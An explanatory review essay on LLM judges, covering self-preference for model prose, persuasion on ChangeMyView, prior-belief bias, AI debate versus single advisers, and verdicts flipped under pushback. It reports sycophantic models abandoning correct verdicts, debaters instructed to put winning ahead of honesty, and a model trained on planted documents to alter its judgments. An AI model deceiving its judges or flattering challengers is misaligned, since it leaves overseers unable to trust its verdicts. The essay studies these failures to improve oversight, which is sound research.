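Training made the wrong answers from Wen and colleagues' models more convincing. Here, the system under evaluation writes in the favoured style without such training. The risk is greatest when an LLM judge compares a model's work with a person's, for example to decide whether the model has reached expert level, because part of the model's lead may come from its prose. When both answers come from models, much, but not all, of this advantage should cancel out. The five judges in the original experiment chose GPT-3.5's product descriptions over the sellers' only 55% to 76% of the time, much less often than they chose GPT-4's.

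The preference could also enter a reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time, as the language models did, would score them about 2.1 points higher than the human-written ones. A reward model that matched people's choices would score them about 0.6 points lower. But the answers compared in training usually both come from models, so the effect would depend on how strongly each answer shows the preferred style.

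Using a judge from a different company would remove self-preference, but not a taste that models share. Xu and colleagues told the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. This cut Llama 3.3's preference from 79 to 30 points, but GPT-4o's only from 82 to 61. They also had each judge vote alongside two small models that had little preference for their own text, which brought GPT-4o down to 30 points. Replacing the small models' votes with random ones would have halved the preference to 41, so much of the improvement may be noise, which would also make the panel less responsive to real quality.

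Telling the judge who wrote each text can introduce a larger bias in the opposite direction. When Haverals and Martin labelled the passages, both people and models favoured whichever version was labelled as human. Swapping the labels changed the models' choices by 34.3 points and people's by 13.7. One exercise had a checkable answer because it banned the letter "e", which GPT-4 used nine times. When GPT-4's attempt was labelled as human, models chose it in 23 of 36 trials and people in 6 of 33. Language models are poor at checking individual letters, which probably made them rely more on the label.

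Giving the judge more evidence may work better. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had nine models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, score cover letters written by 11 models. The judges largely agreed on which models wrote the best letters for the same candidates. The largest average advantage for any writing model was 0.45 points when judges saw only the letter, and 0.12 when they also saw the candidate's CV. The study had no human judges or human-written letters, so it can't show whether these newer models still prefer machine prose more than people do.

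## Arguments that changed people's minds, shown to language models

On Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to dispute it. When a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster answers with the symbol Δ, or "delta". In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) showed such replies to eight language models. The models' verdicts matched the posters' only slightly better than chance.

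### How closely the models matched the posters

The researchers took 2,262 posts where the poster had given a delta to a direct reply, without further discussion. They matched each successful reply with a randomly chosen unsuccessful reply to the same post, making 3,016 pairs. They showed the models one reply at a time and prompted them to judge, in the role of the poster, whether it had changed their view. A substantial adjustment counted as a change.

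Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. If pₒ is the share of verdicts on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Half the replies in the sample had succeeded, so a model that guessed would be right half the time, however often it said yes. That makes pₑ equal to 0.5 and kappa equal to 2pₒ − 1. The results ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, which means that the models matched the posters on 54% to 59% of replies.

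The models made similar numbers of errors but different kinds. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4.7 were resistant, and erred mostly by missing replies that had worked. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite were receptive, and erred mostly by accepting replies that had failed. MiniMax-M2.5 made both errors about equally often. The table shows the most resistant and most receptive models, along with Gemini's results when the prompt asked it to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer.

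| Model and role | Missed persuasions, share of all verdicts | False persuasions, share of all verdicts | Successful replies accepted | Unsuccessful replies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 as poster | 30.9% | 13.4% | 38.2% | 26.8% |
| Gemini as poster | 8.0% | 37.6% | 84.0% | 75.2% |
| Gemini as observer | 38.2% | 8.6% | 23.6% | 17.2% |

In the poster's role, GLM-4.7 and Gemini were almost equally good at telling successful replies from unsuccessful ones, with a d′ of 0.32 and 0.31. But Gemini was more lenient, with a c of −0.84 compared with 0.46 for GLM-4.7.

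That leniency depended heavily on the prompt. All eight models accepted fewer replies when told to act as observers than when told to act as the poster. Gemini changed its verdict on 59% of replies and became highly resistant as an observer, while GLM-4.7 changed only 10% of its verdicts. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the poster gives way to the challenger out of sycophancy. They note that people tend to make the opposite error, believing that persuasive messages affect others more than themselves.

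These figures can't show whether models are easier to persuade than people. Half of the replies persuaded the posters only because of how the replies were sampled, so that rate doesn't measure how often people on the forum change their minds. If most replies on the forum fail, even GLM-4.7, which accepted 27% of the unsuccessful replies, could be easier to persuade than the posters were.

### Which replies worked

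Chen and colleagues estimated how several features of a reply related to its success, separately for the posters and for the eight models combined. An odds ratio above 1 means replies with more of a feature succeeded more often. A ratio of 1.46, for example, would raise a 50% chance of success to 59%.

| Feature of the reply | Posters | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links | 1.16 | 1.11 |
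| Novelty (few words in common with the post) | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Assertive words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01* |
| Lists and similar formatting | 1.06* | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03* | 0.90 |

\* Not statistically significant.

Longer replies and replies with links did better with both posters and models. The clearest difference was that more novel replies did better with posters but worse with models. A judge that behaves this way could undervalue an answer for raising a point the question left out.

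The study's abstract lists formatting among the things that models favour, but formatting had almost the same size of effect on models and posters. Only the models' result was statistically significant, probably because the models gave eight verdicts on each reply and the posters only one. Assertive wording had a significant effect only on the posters, but the difference between the two effects (1.07 and 1.01) is small enough to be due to chance.

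Chen and colleagues also report that a long original post made the models harder to persuade but had much less effect on people. The sample can't support that comparison, because each pair contains one success and one failure on the same post. The length of a post therefore can't by itself predict which replies its author accepted.

None of these figures strictly measures a persuasion effect, because nobody lengthened a reply or added a link to one. Long replies may simply contain better arguments.

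### Emotion and credibility

The researchers had GPT-5.1 label each reply for appeals to reason, emotion, and credibility (such as the writer's experience or an expert's authority). Replies that appealed only to emotion had persuaded the poster 41.7% of the time, but the models accepted them 24.3% of the time on average. These made up 1% of the sample, or about 60 replies, so the 95% interval for the posters' figure is roughly 29% to 54%. The models probably gave emotional appeals less weight than the posters did, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

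Posters accepted 42.9% of replies that appealed to both emotion and credibility, close to their rate for emotion alone. The models accepted 49.1%, twice their rate for emotion alone. This fits the study's conclusion that credibility influences models more, but fewer than 100 replies used that combination. The evidence is firmer for replies that made all three appeals, because there were about 900 of them. Posters accepted 57.1% of these and the models 65.9%. However, the leniency of the receptive models could explain part of that gap, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of credibility from that of the other two appeals.

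Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models act as jurors and found that an emotional statement from the defendant could backfire, because jurors may read it as a sign of guilt or inconsistency. Wu likens this to how human juries behave, so it isn't clearly a difference between people and models. In the war-crimes appeal, by contrast, GPT-4o disregarded how sympathetic the defendant was.

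### Guessing what will change a stranger's mind

In the ChangeMyView experiment, the models had to play the poster or predict the poster's reaction, rather than give their own opinions. They knew only what the post revealed about that person. A model that wrongly predicts a reply will succeed has misjudged the poster, which is different from being persuaded by a bad argument.

The dataset can also count a good argument as a failure. The poster may never have read it, or may have accepted it after further discussion. Deltas don't distinguish partial concessions from complete changes of mind.

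The experiment did not test how well people other than the posters could do the models' task. If they also agreed with the posters at a kappa of about 0.15, the result would mean only that it is hard to guess what will change a stranger's mind. Two of the researchers agreed with each other at a kappa of just 0.45 on a question that seems easier, whether a post's main claim concerned a fact, a value or a policy.

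The models agreed with one another (kappas from 0.19 to 0.55) more than with the posters. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that language models share a way of judging arguments that differs from people's. But human outsiders might also agree with one another more than with the posters, since they would all be judging how convincing a reply seems in general. Seven of the eight models gave mostly the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the experiment, so randomness in the models' answers explains little of the disagreement.

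### Debate speeches with a human baseline

*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compares models with a second human rater. It uses 631 opening speeches on 76 debate topics. People gave 152 of the speeches, and older computer systems wrote or assembled the rest. Fifteen people rated each speech from 1 to 5, and 23 models rated the speeches using similar instructions.

Some models agreed with individual raters about as closely as the raters agreed with one another, and Qwen2.5-72B agreed with them even more closely. Larger models generally ranked the speeches in an order closer to that of the average human ratings, although o3, one of the most advanced models tested, did relatively poorly. But Qwen2.5-72B agreed only slightly with the ChangeMyView posters.

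The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Averaging 15 people's ratings removes much of the variation between individuals, while a delta records one person's reaction to a challenge to their own opinion. Dementaviciute and colleagues describe a similar split among automated tests of persuasiveness, where tests that score arguments agree well with human judgments but tests that measure changes in belief have a mixed record. A model can therefore judge accurately how convincing a speech is to a typical listener but still predict poorly whom it will convince.

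People and models can also agree on the order of the speeches but give them very different scores. People and Qwen2.5-72B both gave the human speeches an average of about 4. But Qwen gave speeches by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, an average of about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. The study suggests that having many raters per speech smooths out individual extremes. That could narrow the spread of the human scores, but it wouldn't raise the average for a whole group of speeches.

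Fluency is a more likely explanation. According to the study, GPT-2's speeches may flow better than those assembled from human-written arguments but make weaker points. The gap between Qwen and people was smaller for the assembled speeches. People may therefore have given GPT-2 credit for smooth prose when Qwen did not, which would mean fluency persuades people more than it persuades Qwen. This is a guess, because no one varied fluency on its own.

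The five best judges also rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of expert human debaters. No people rated the new speeches, and the experts' speeches were transcripts of spoken debates, so they were less tidy. The judges' ratings alone don't show that GPT-4.1 argues better than the experts, given how strongly models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions.

### Ratings with and without an argument

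Asking evaluators for their own opinion, with and without showing them an argument, comes closer to measuring persuasion. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) did this with 100 common-sense questions. For each question, GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against both the accepted answer and a wrong one. Seventeen models and groups of five people then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 to 5. The table shows how far the arguments moved the average rating, as a range across the two sources of questions.

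| Argument | People | OpenAI models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a wrong answer | +0.45 to +0.47 | +0.88 to +1.03 | +0.82 to +0.92 |
| For the right answer | −0.44 to −0.26 | +0.25 to +0.26 | +0.31 to +0.42 |
| Against the right answer | −1.39 to −1.08 | −1.74 to −1.70 | −1.21 to −1.09 |

Arguments for a wrong answer moved the models about twice as far as they moved people. Arguments against the right answer moved OpenAI's models the most, possibly because those models favoured GPT-4o's writing. These arguments moved the other models about as far as they moved people.

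When both answers came with a supporting argument, however, people rated right answers lower and wrong ones higher, which narrowed the gap between the two by 0.73 to 0.89 points. The models raised their ratings of both, so their gap narrowed by only 0.40 to 0.78 points. By this measure, the arguments weakened people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones more than they weakened the models'.

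Surprisingly, people rated right answers lower when shown arguments for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious implies that it is less certain than it seems. Another possible explanation is that the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, whose raters may have been more generous. If they were more generous by about a third of a point, the arguments hardly lowered people's ratings of right answers, and arguments for wrong answers shifted people's ratings nearly as much as the models'. The gap between right and wrong answers would still have narrowed by the same amount, because the difference in generosity would affect both equally.

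The models were also old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and the arguments that most convince people may not be the ones that most convince models. The researchers chose GPT-4o to write the arguments after four people preferred its attempts to those of three other models.

### A claim and its negation

Evaluators can also misjudge an argument because they already have an opinion about its conclusion. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* using claims without supporting reasons. On a persuasiveness scale from 1 to 7, a model gave 1 to the statement that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19 and 6 to the statement that it cannot. Human raters gave both a 1 because neither offers any evidence.

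Across 15 models, the negation of a harmful or false claim always scored higher than the claim, by up to 3.4 points. Zahraei and colleagues tried four prompts, including an instruction to judge the rhetoric whether or not the model agreed with it, but none removed the bias. In 88% of the failures whose explanations they examined, the model wrote that the statement lacked evidence but still gave it a high score, often because the statement was generally accepted as true.

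A model's beliefs can affect its ratings even when the person being discussed doesn't exist, so the effect can't be due only to true statements being more likely to convince people. The researchers invented a man, Dr. Soriel Anvik, and trained a small model, OLMo-3 7B, on 1,002 documents praising him. Afterwards, its score for the bare statement that he is smart rose from 1 to 6, while its score for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on 836 critical documents had the reverse effect. The average shifts were smaller, between 1.0 and 1.7 points.

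Preference training may strengthen this bias. The researchers tested one model, Tulu 3, at successive stages of training. On misinformation, the gap between a claim and its negation was 2.44 points after training on example answers. It rose to 3.29 after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and stayed about the same after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

### People's beliefs also colour their ratings

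People don't always separate an argument from its conclusion either. Deans-Browne and Singmann (*For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, 2025) asked people for their views on eight political claims and had them rate arguments about each. Participants could tell good arguments from bad ones, but their own views affected the ratings more than the quality of the arguments did. Hedrih (*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, 2025) reports that the effect of agreeing with a claim was about three times as large as the effect of argument quality.

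One experiment used arguments whose evidence contradicted itself. The left-wing and right-wing versions contained essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants on each side gave higher ratings to the version that ended with their own view.

Zahraei and colleagues found a similar bias when models rated essays that had the same structure but different conclusions. Gemma-2-9B scored a well-written essay with a harmful conclusion 3.40 points lower, and GPT-4o-mini scored it 2.76 points lower, but Llama-3.1-8B scored it only 0.24 points lower. The scales and topics differ too much to show whether people or models are more biased in this way. However, when the models believed a bare assertion, they treated it as persuasive even though it contained no argument, a mistake that people avoided.

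### Why belief makes a judge both stubborn and easy to please

Some resistance to contrary arguments is reasonable. Suppose a judge is 95% sure that a claim is true (odds of 19 to 1), and a good argument should multiply or divide the odds by four. A good argument for the claim raises the judge's confidence to 98.7%, and an equally good one against it lowers that confidence to 83%, so the judge still accepts the claim. A judge with no opinion would move from 50% to 80% or 20%.

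The bias makes the judge even harder to persuade against its existing beliefs. If it underrates an opposing argument because it disagrees with the conclusion, it may divide the odds by only 1.2 instead of four, and its confidence then falls only to 94%. The judge may also treat a bare statement of something it already believes as a good argument and become more confident, although the statement provides no new evidence and should leave the odds unchanged.

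Sticking to its existing belief protects a judge from persuasive wrong answers when that belief is correct. When the belief is mistaken, the judge accepts a wrong answer even without a clever argument, and may reject a right answer despite a good one. A test that measures only the effect of persuasion could miss this problem, because the judge accepts the wrong answer with or without the persuasive cue.

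Better evidence doesn't always persuade a model. Zahraei and colleagues gave models a supposedly authoritative document supporting a claim and asked them to check the claim against it. When the claim was misinformation, Gemma-2-9B overrode the document 90% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 39% and OLMo-3 19%. Overriding the document is right if the task is to judge what is true, but a judge that also overrides an accurate source because its own knowledge is out of date will mark a correct answer wrong.

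Asking a model judge for reasoning can make its scores more biased. In one test, two debaters gave speeches with the same structure, and the models scored the one on the true side higher. On harmful topics, OLMo-3's preference for that side rose from 0.36 points to 2.86 when the prompt asked for explicit reasoning, because its stated reasons were then about factual accuracy instead of the quality of the speech.

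The models' own opinions may also have affected the ChangeMyView results. The prompt gave them the poster's opinion, but they may still have judged replies by their own. A model that already shared the challenger's view could have accepted a weak reply, and one that agreed with the poster could have rejected a strong reply. Chen and colleagues didn't measure the models' own opinions on each topic, so some of the receptiveness they found may have been existing agreement with the challenger.

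## One adviser or two debaters: human and model judges of contested facts

In the ChangeMyView experiment, the models read one reply at a time, and nobody pointed out its flaws. An opponent who did so might protect an evaluator from a persuasive wrong argument. In AI debate, two copies of a model defend opposite answers and a judge picks one. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which a single adviser defends one answer, which is wrong half the time. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested both formats on human and model judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, and both kinds of judge were more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

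### The experiment with Covid claims

The researchers used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the adviser and both debaters. The researchers instructed it to put winning ahead of honesty, and it could quote from a collection of web pages, some accurate and some misinformation. The judges could not see these sources. They said whether the claim was true and how confident they were, both before and after three rounds of argument with a chance to ask questions.

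Rahman and colleagues chose 68 judges from a survey of 650 people. Half held mainstream views about Covid, and half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks do not work. All 68 first heard single advisers, in 448 sessions. The researchers then picked the 51 who had engaged most thoughtfully to judge 448 debates. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful, which could explain part of debate's advantage. But their initial answers were only slightly more accurate, at 63.2% correct compared with 61.4% in the single-adviser sessions.

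| Judge | Accuracy after one adviser | Accuracy after two debaters |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | Above 50% | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.7% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona, hidden from the speakers | Above 58% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona, known to the speakers | Above 59% | 78.5% |

Debate beat the single adviser for every kind of judge. Qwen had the widest gap, at 19.0 points, which is the basis for the lower limits in the table.

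Each persona gave GPT-4o the age, politics, education and Covid beliefs of one of the human judges. Rahman and colleagues consider the persona judges promising supervisors because they were more accurate than people. It isn't clear why the personas helped. They did not make GPT-4o judge debates more like the people it was imitating, since it agreed with the human verdicts 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. GPT-4o may also have known many of the answers already, because the claims are about a heavily documented subject.

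### What a wrong adviser costs

The average for a single adviser hides two large, opposite effects. The figures below combine Rahman and colleagues' results for judges who initially agreed with the adviser and those who initially disagreed.

| Human judges | Accuracy before and after a right adviser | Accuracy before and after a wrong adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62% → 84% | 61% → 37% |
| Mainstream | 63% → 86% | 64% → 29% |
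| Sceptical | 61% → 82% | 58% → 47% |

An adviser assigned the correct answer raised accuracy by 22 points, and one assigned the wrong answer lowered it by 24. People agreed with the adviser's assigned position half the time before hearing any argument and 73% of the time afterwards. Advisers were more persuasive when they were right. They persuaded 75% of the people who had started out wrong, while wrong advisers persuaded 51% of those who had started out right. Sceptics resisted wrong advisers much better than mainstream judges did but accepted right ones almost as often, so general distrust of the AI doesn't explain the difference.

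GPT-4o and Qwen also became more accurate when the adviser was right and much less accurate when it was wrong, both on the Covid claims and on a set of climate claims that only models judged. GPT-4o did better with a stronger adviser and worse with a weaker one, while Qwen was swayed equally by both.

A skilled adviser helps a judge only if the adviser is also right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. One would expect this when the adviser is wrong half the time, because a judge who always agrees with such an adviser will be right half the time, whatever the judge already knew.

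### Why an opponent helps

Suppose a judge has no idea which of two answers is right. The best case for the right answer multiplies its odds by five, and the best case for the wrong answer multiplies that answer's odds by three. A right adviser leaves the judge 83% confident in the truth and a wrong one 25%, for an average of 54%. Hearing both cases leaves the judge 63% confident, at odds of 5 to 3. Compared with a single adviser, debate lowers the judge's confidence in the truth when the adviser is right, but raises it by more when the adviser is wrong. People's accuracy in the Covid experiment followed this pattern, at 84% with a right adviser, 70% with debate and 37% with a wrong adviser.

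A careful judge could make part of this correction alone by remembering that a determined adviser can argue for either answer, so a good argument by itself proves little. The judge needs to know whether the argument is better than the one for the other side, which is hard to tell without knowing what the adviser left out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many human errors in an earlier consultancy experiment to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. An opponent has a reason to bring that evidence up. In the Covid experiment, speakers pointed to conflicting evidence in 67% of debates but only 43% to 56% of single-adviser sessions.

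Debate worked better than a single adviser for mainstream judges only because it was less likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one. This happened in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. Both formats corrected a mistaken judge in about 15% of sessions.

Debate also made people's confidence more reliable. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Debate improved people's score from 0.272 to 0.231. A single adviser worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 people would have scored by always saying 50%.

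The benefit of debate over a single adviser depends on how often the adviser is wrong. If people had responded to right and wrong advisers as they did here, they would have judged more accurately with a single adviser than with a debate whenever the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time. Assigning the adviser the wrong answer half the time is a reasonable way to test resistance to misleading advice, but it makes ordinary advice look worse than it is.

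### Order of speaking and strength of the speakers

Debate protects the judge less when the debaters are unequally skilled. If the debater with the wrong answer is the better advocate, the odds in the example above could become 3 to 5, and the judge would be only 38% confident in the right answer. Rahman and colleagues found that debate was steadier than a single adviser, but its results still depended on how strong the debating models were. GPT-4o's verdicts also depended more than Qwen's on whether the debater with the right answer spoke first.

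*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), which shares some researchers with a 2026 experiment described below, found that the second speaker had a significant advantage when debaters took turns. The second speaker can answer the first, so having both write at the same time removes one source of unfairness. Models were also more persuasive when they defended positions they already held. That would favour the truth on factual questions if models mostly believe true things, but the 2025 study used subjective questions. However, when evaluators compared arguments in pairs, they rated those that went against the model's own beliefs as better.

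### Debates over a text the judge cannot see

The Covid judges depended on the speakers for evidence, as did the judges in an earlier experiment, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Those judges answered reading-comprehension questions about passages that only the speakers could see. Both human and model judges were more accurate with two debaters than with a single adviser, and humans were more accurate than models in every format.

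Debate helped judges less when they could see everything the debaters could. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weak models judge stronger ones on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer the question directly, according to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). So when texts are hidden from judges, some of debate's success may come from bringing out evidence rather than from helping judges see through bad arguments.

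### Stronger debaters and judges who already know the answer

Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate 100 questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each question had one true and one false statement, and the debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously. Each person judged only one case. The table gives accuracy before and after the debate, from runs in which the researchers did not try to plant a belief in the models.

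| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6%* |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5%* |

\* Statistically significant change.

The human judges' gain of 16 points probably overstates the benefit. They started below 50%, so a debate that only led them to guess at random would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points. Two other groups read the debates in the same way before discussing them, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, though neither gain was significant. Together, the three groups improved from about 48% to 59%, which is still a useful gain.

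Debate helped people more than it helped most of the models, but the larger models still ended up far more accurate than people. Carro and colleagues suggest that the models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so a debate could tell them little and could easily confuse them. Gemma, a small model, finished near chance even though debaters argued for both the true and the false answers, which suggests that hearing both sides does little for a judge that cannot follow the arguments.

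With a single adviser, people's accuracy barely changed (51.3% before, 48.8% after), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell significantly, from 84.4% to 76.6%. The adviser was wrong half the time, so if right advice did not lower Sonnet's accuracy, wrong advice must have lowered it by 16 to 31 points. That range includes the 24-point drop for people in the Covid experiment. The two experiments used different questions and advisers, but there is no sign that Sonnet was much harder to mislead than people, even though it was far more accurate before the advice.

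The researchers also told Sonnet, in its instructions, to hold either the right or the wrong general view of each topic. A debate then tended to entrench whichever view it had:

| View given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Accuracy before and after one adviser | Accuracy before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92% → 75% | 91% → 93% |
| Wrong | 11% → 21% | 13% → 8% |

A judge that sees both cases can find support for what it already thinks. With a single adviser, it sees only one case, which is harmful when the adviser is wrong but can correct a mistaken judge when the adviser is right. Not every model behaved this way; for example, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% when it had been given the wrong view. These models were also told to hold a view, which may differ from having a mistaken belief of their own.

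### An adviser who argues for its own answer

In ordinary training, an evaluator reads an answer and the argument for it, with no opposing argument. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied a version of consultancy closer to this setup in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle and defended its solution, right or wrong, to a weaker model. In the debate version, a critic also read the solution and could agree or disagree with it. The study used no human judges.

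In three of the five model pairings, adding the critic lowered the judge's false approval rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct answers the judge rejected stayed roughly the same. Those three included Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5. In the remaining two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic had written. In the others, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's objection without testing it. Adding a critic can also make a judge check the solution less often. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution itself 82% of the time after hearing only the solver, but 31% of the time with a critic present.

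The critic's opening message provided almost all of the benefit. In the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with or without the later rounds 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming problems, adding a second adviser instead of a critic did not work as well as debate, so the benefit there came from independent criticism and not just from more argument. One critique per answer takes little enough compute for a developer to use when scoring answers in training, provided the critic can spot errors that the judge misses.

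### Whether the format matters more than the judge

In the Covid experiment, the format affected accuracy more than the type of judge did. Replacing one adviser with two debaters raised accuracy by 10 points for people and 19 for Qwen. After a debate, people, GPT-4o and Qwen were all within a point of one another, and only the persona judges differed by more, at about eight points. Carro and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. The larger models reached 79% to 96% accuracy after debates, compared with 58% for people, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy differed by no more than about two points between the formats.

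The judge's prior knowledge probably explains most of this difference. Format matters more when the judge depends on the speakers for evidence, as people usually do on an unfamiliar subject. When a model can already answer correctly on its own, that ability matters more than the format, though a single wrong adviser can still persuade it to change some correct answers. In the Covid experiment, whether the single adviser was right mattered more than either the format or the kind of judge. People's final accuracy was 47 points higher when that adviser was right.

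## Judges challenged after their verdict, and rhetoric placed inside answers

In the debate experiments, judges heard the arguments before giving a final answer. People can also try to persuade a judge by disputing a verdict it has already given, or by including sentences in an answer that are meant to raise its score. LLM judges reversed many of their verdicts when challenged repeatedly, but rhetoric in wrong answers changed their scores much less. The main study of each kind tested no people, so the nearest human evidence comes from a different task.

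### Nine judges under pressure

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether a chatbot's reply was safe, a statement was toxic, or a machine had written a text. The models judged each set of items twice, once with a two-way verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe" and once on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers mostly chose borderline items, because judges were likely to be unsure about them.

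Each judge first gave a verdict under no pressure, and the study then tested the verdict's stability in three ways. Mechanical consistency is how well the verdict holds up under changes that carry no information, such as repeating the prompt, adding a string of random characters or swapping the order of two opposing arguments. Single-turn conviction is how well it holds up under one scripted challenge, which expressed mild doubt, gave a counterargument, or claimed that an expert or three independent reviewers disagreed. Multi-turn persistence is how well it holds up under ten turns of pressure. In the hardest version, another model read the conversation and tailored each new challenge to it. On the five-point scale, only a move of at least two points counted as a flip.

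The meaningless changes flipped between 2% and 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Sustained pressure flipped many more. The table gives averages over the nine judges for the most stable and least stable of the 14 tasks.

| Pressure | Flips on the most stable task | Flips on the least stable task |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 10% | 45% |
| Counterargument | 2% | 44% |
| Claimed expert disagreement | 4% | 47% |
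| Claimed disagreement of three reviewers | 19% | 71% |
| Rotation of all four scripts | 16% | 64% |
| Challenges written by another model | 62% | 91% |

The study's summary gives a range of 25% to 71% for scripted pushback, but this matches only the results for two-way verdicts when the pushback claimed that three reviewers disagreed. Its range for the model persuader, 62% to 91%, appears to count an item as flipped if any of three persuaders succeeded. The average flip rate at the tenth turn is a better guide to what one persuader can do. It was 54.5% for two-way verdicts and 44.5% on the five-point scale.

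Choosing borderline items raised some of these figures. On an ordinary sample from one of the safety datasets, the scripted challenges flipped 12% to 20% of verdicts, compared with 18% to 29% on the borderline sample. The model persuaders flipped about 70% of verdicts on both samples, so their success there did not depend on choosing borderline items.

### Consistent judges that give way

Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent of the nine judges when nothing of substance changed, flipping 2% of its verdicts. Under sustained pressure it flipped 44%, making it the fourth easiest to sway. Repeating a prompt measures random error, and a judge with very little random error can still abandon its verdict when someone objects.

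This weakens the argument that machines are harder to persuade because they do not tire. A judge that does not tire avoids the mistakes a tired rater makes, but an objection can still persuade it to change its verdict.

Across the nine models, those that were more consistent on repetition tended to be less resistant to pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.78 based on the study's averages. Reasoning is the most likely explanation. The three models that reasoned before answering (Grok-4.1 Reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) were the least consistent and the most resistant. A model that works through an item anew each time has more chances to reach a different verdict, but it may also examine an objection before accepting it. Grok-4.1 kept its verdict under pressure 81% of the time with reasoning and 65% without. Among the six models that did not reason, the correlation was only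 −0.26, which means little with so few models.

The study also had some models try to persuade copies of themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 flipped 70% of its copy's verdicts and 47% of those from other companies' models, which fits the worry that copies of one model share weaknesses. But Grok-4.1 Reasoning flipped only 19% of its copy's verdicts and 36% of those from other companies' models, so the pattern isn't general.

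### Whether the flips were mistakes

Five of the six datasets came with right answers, so a flip in those counted as a correction if it moved towards the right answer and a corruption if it moved away. Corruptions made up between 56% and 63% of flips under the scripted challenges and 70% under the model persuaders. Corrections significantly outnumbered corruptions in only three of 60 combinations of dataset, scale and type of pressure.

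Pressure therefore made the judges less accurate. But this doesn't mean that it was easier to talk them out of right verdicts than wrong ones. The challenger always argued for the opposite of the judge's verdict, and if more verdicts start out right than wrong, more of them are available to corrupt. Let a be the share of verdicts that start out right, and let R and W be the shares of right and wrong verdicts that flip. Then

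share of flips that are corruptions = aR / (aR + (1 − a)W)

If R and W are equal, this share is a. If a judge started out 60% accurate and flipped at random, 60% of its flips would be corruptions, similar to the share for the judges under scripted pressure.

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) reports how GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini responded to challenges after judging pairs of chatbot answers, with human preferences treated as correct. The judges' initial verdicts were right 68% of the time. When challenged, they were slightly more likely to flip a wrong verdict (54%) than a right one (45%). Even so, these rates imply that 64% of the flips replaced a right verdict with a wrong one, because the judges started with about twice as many right verdicts as wrong ones.

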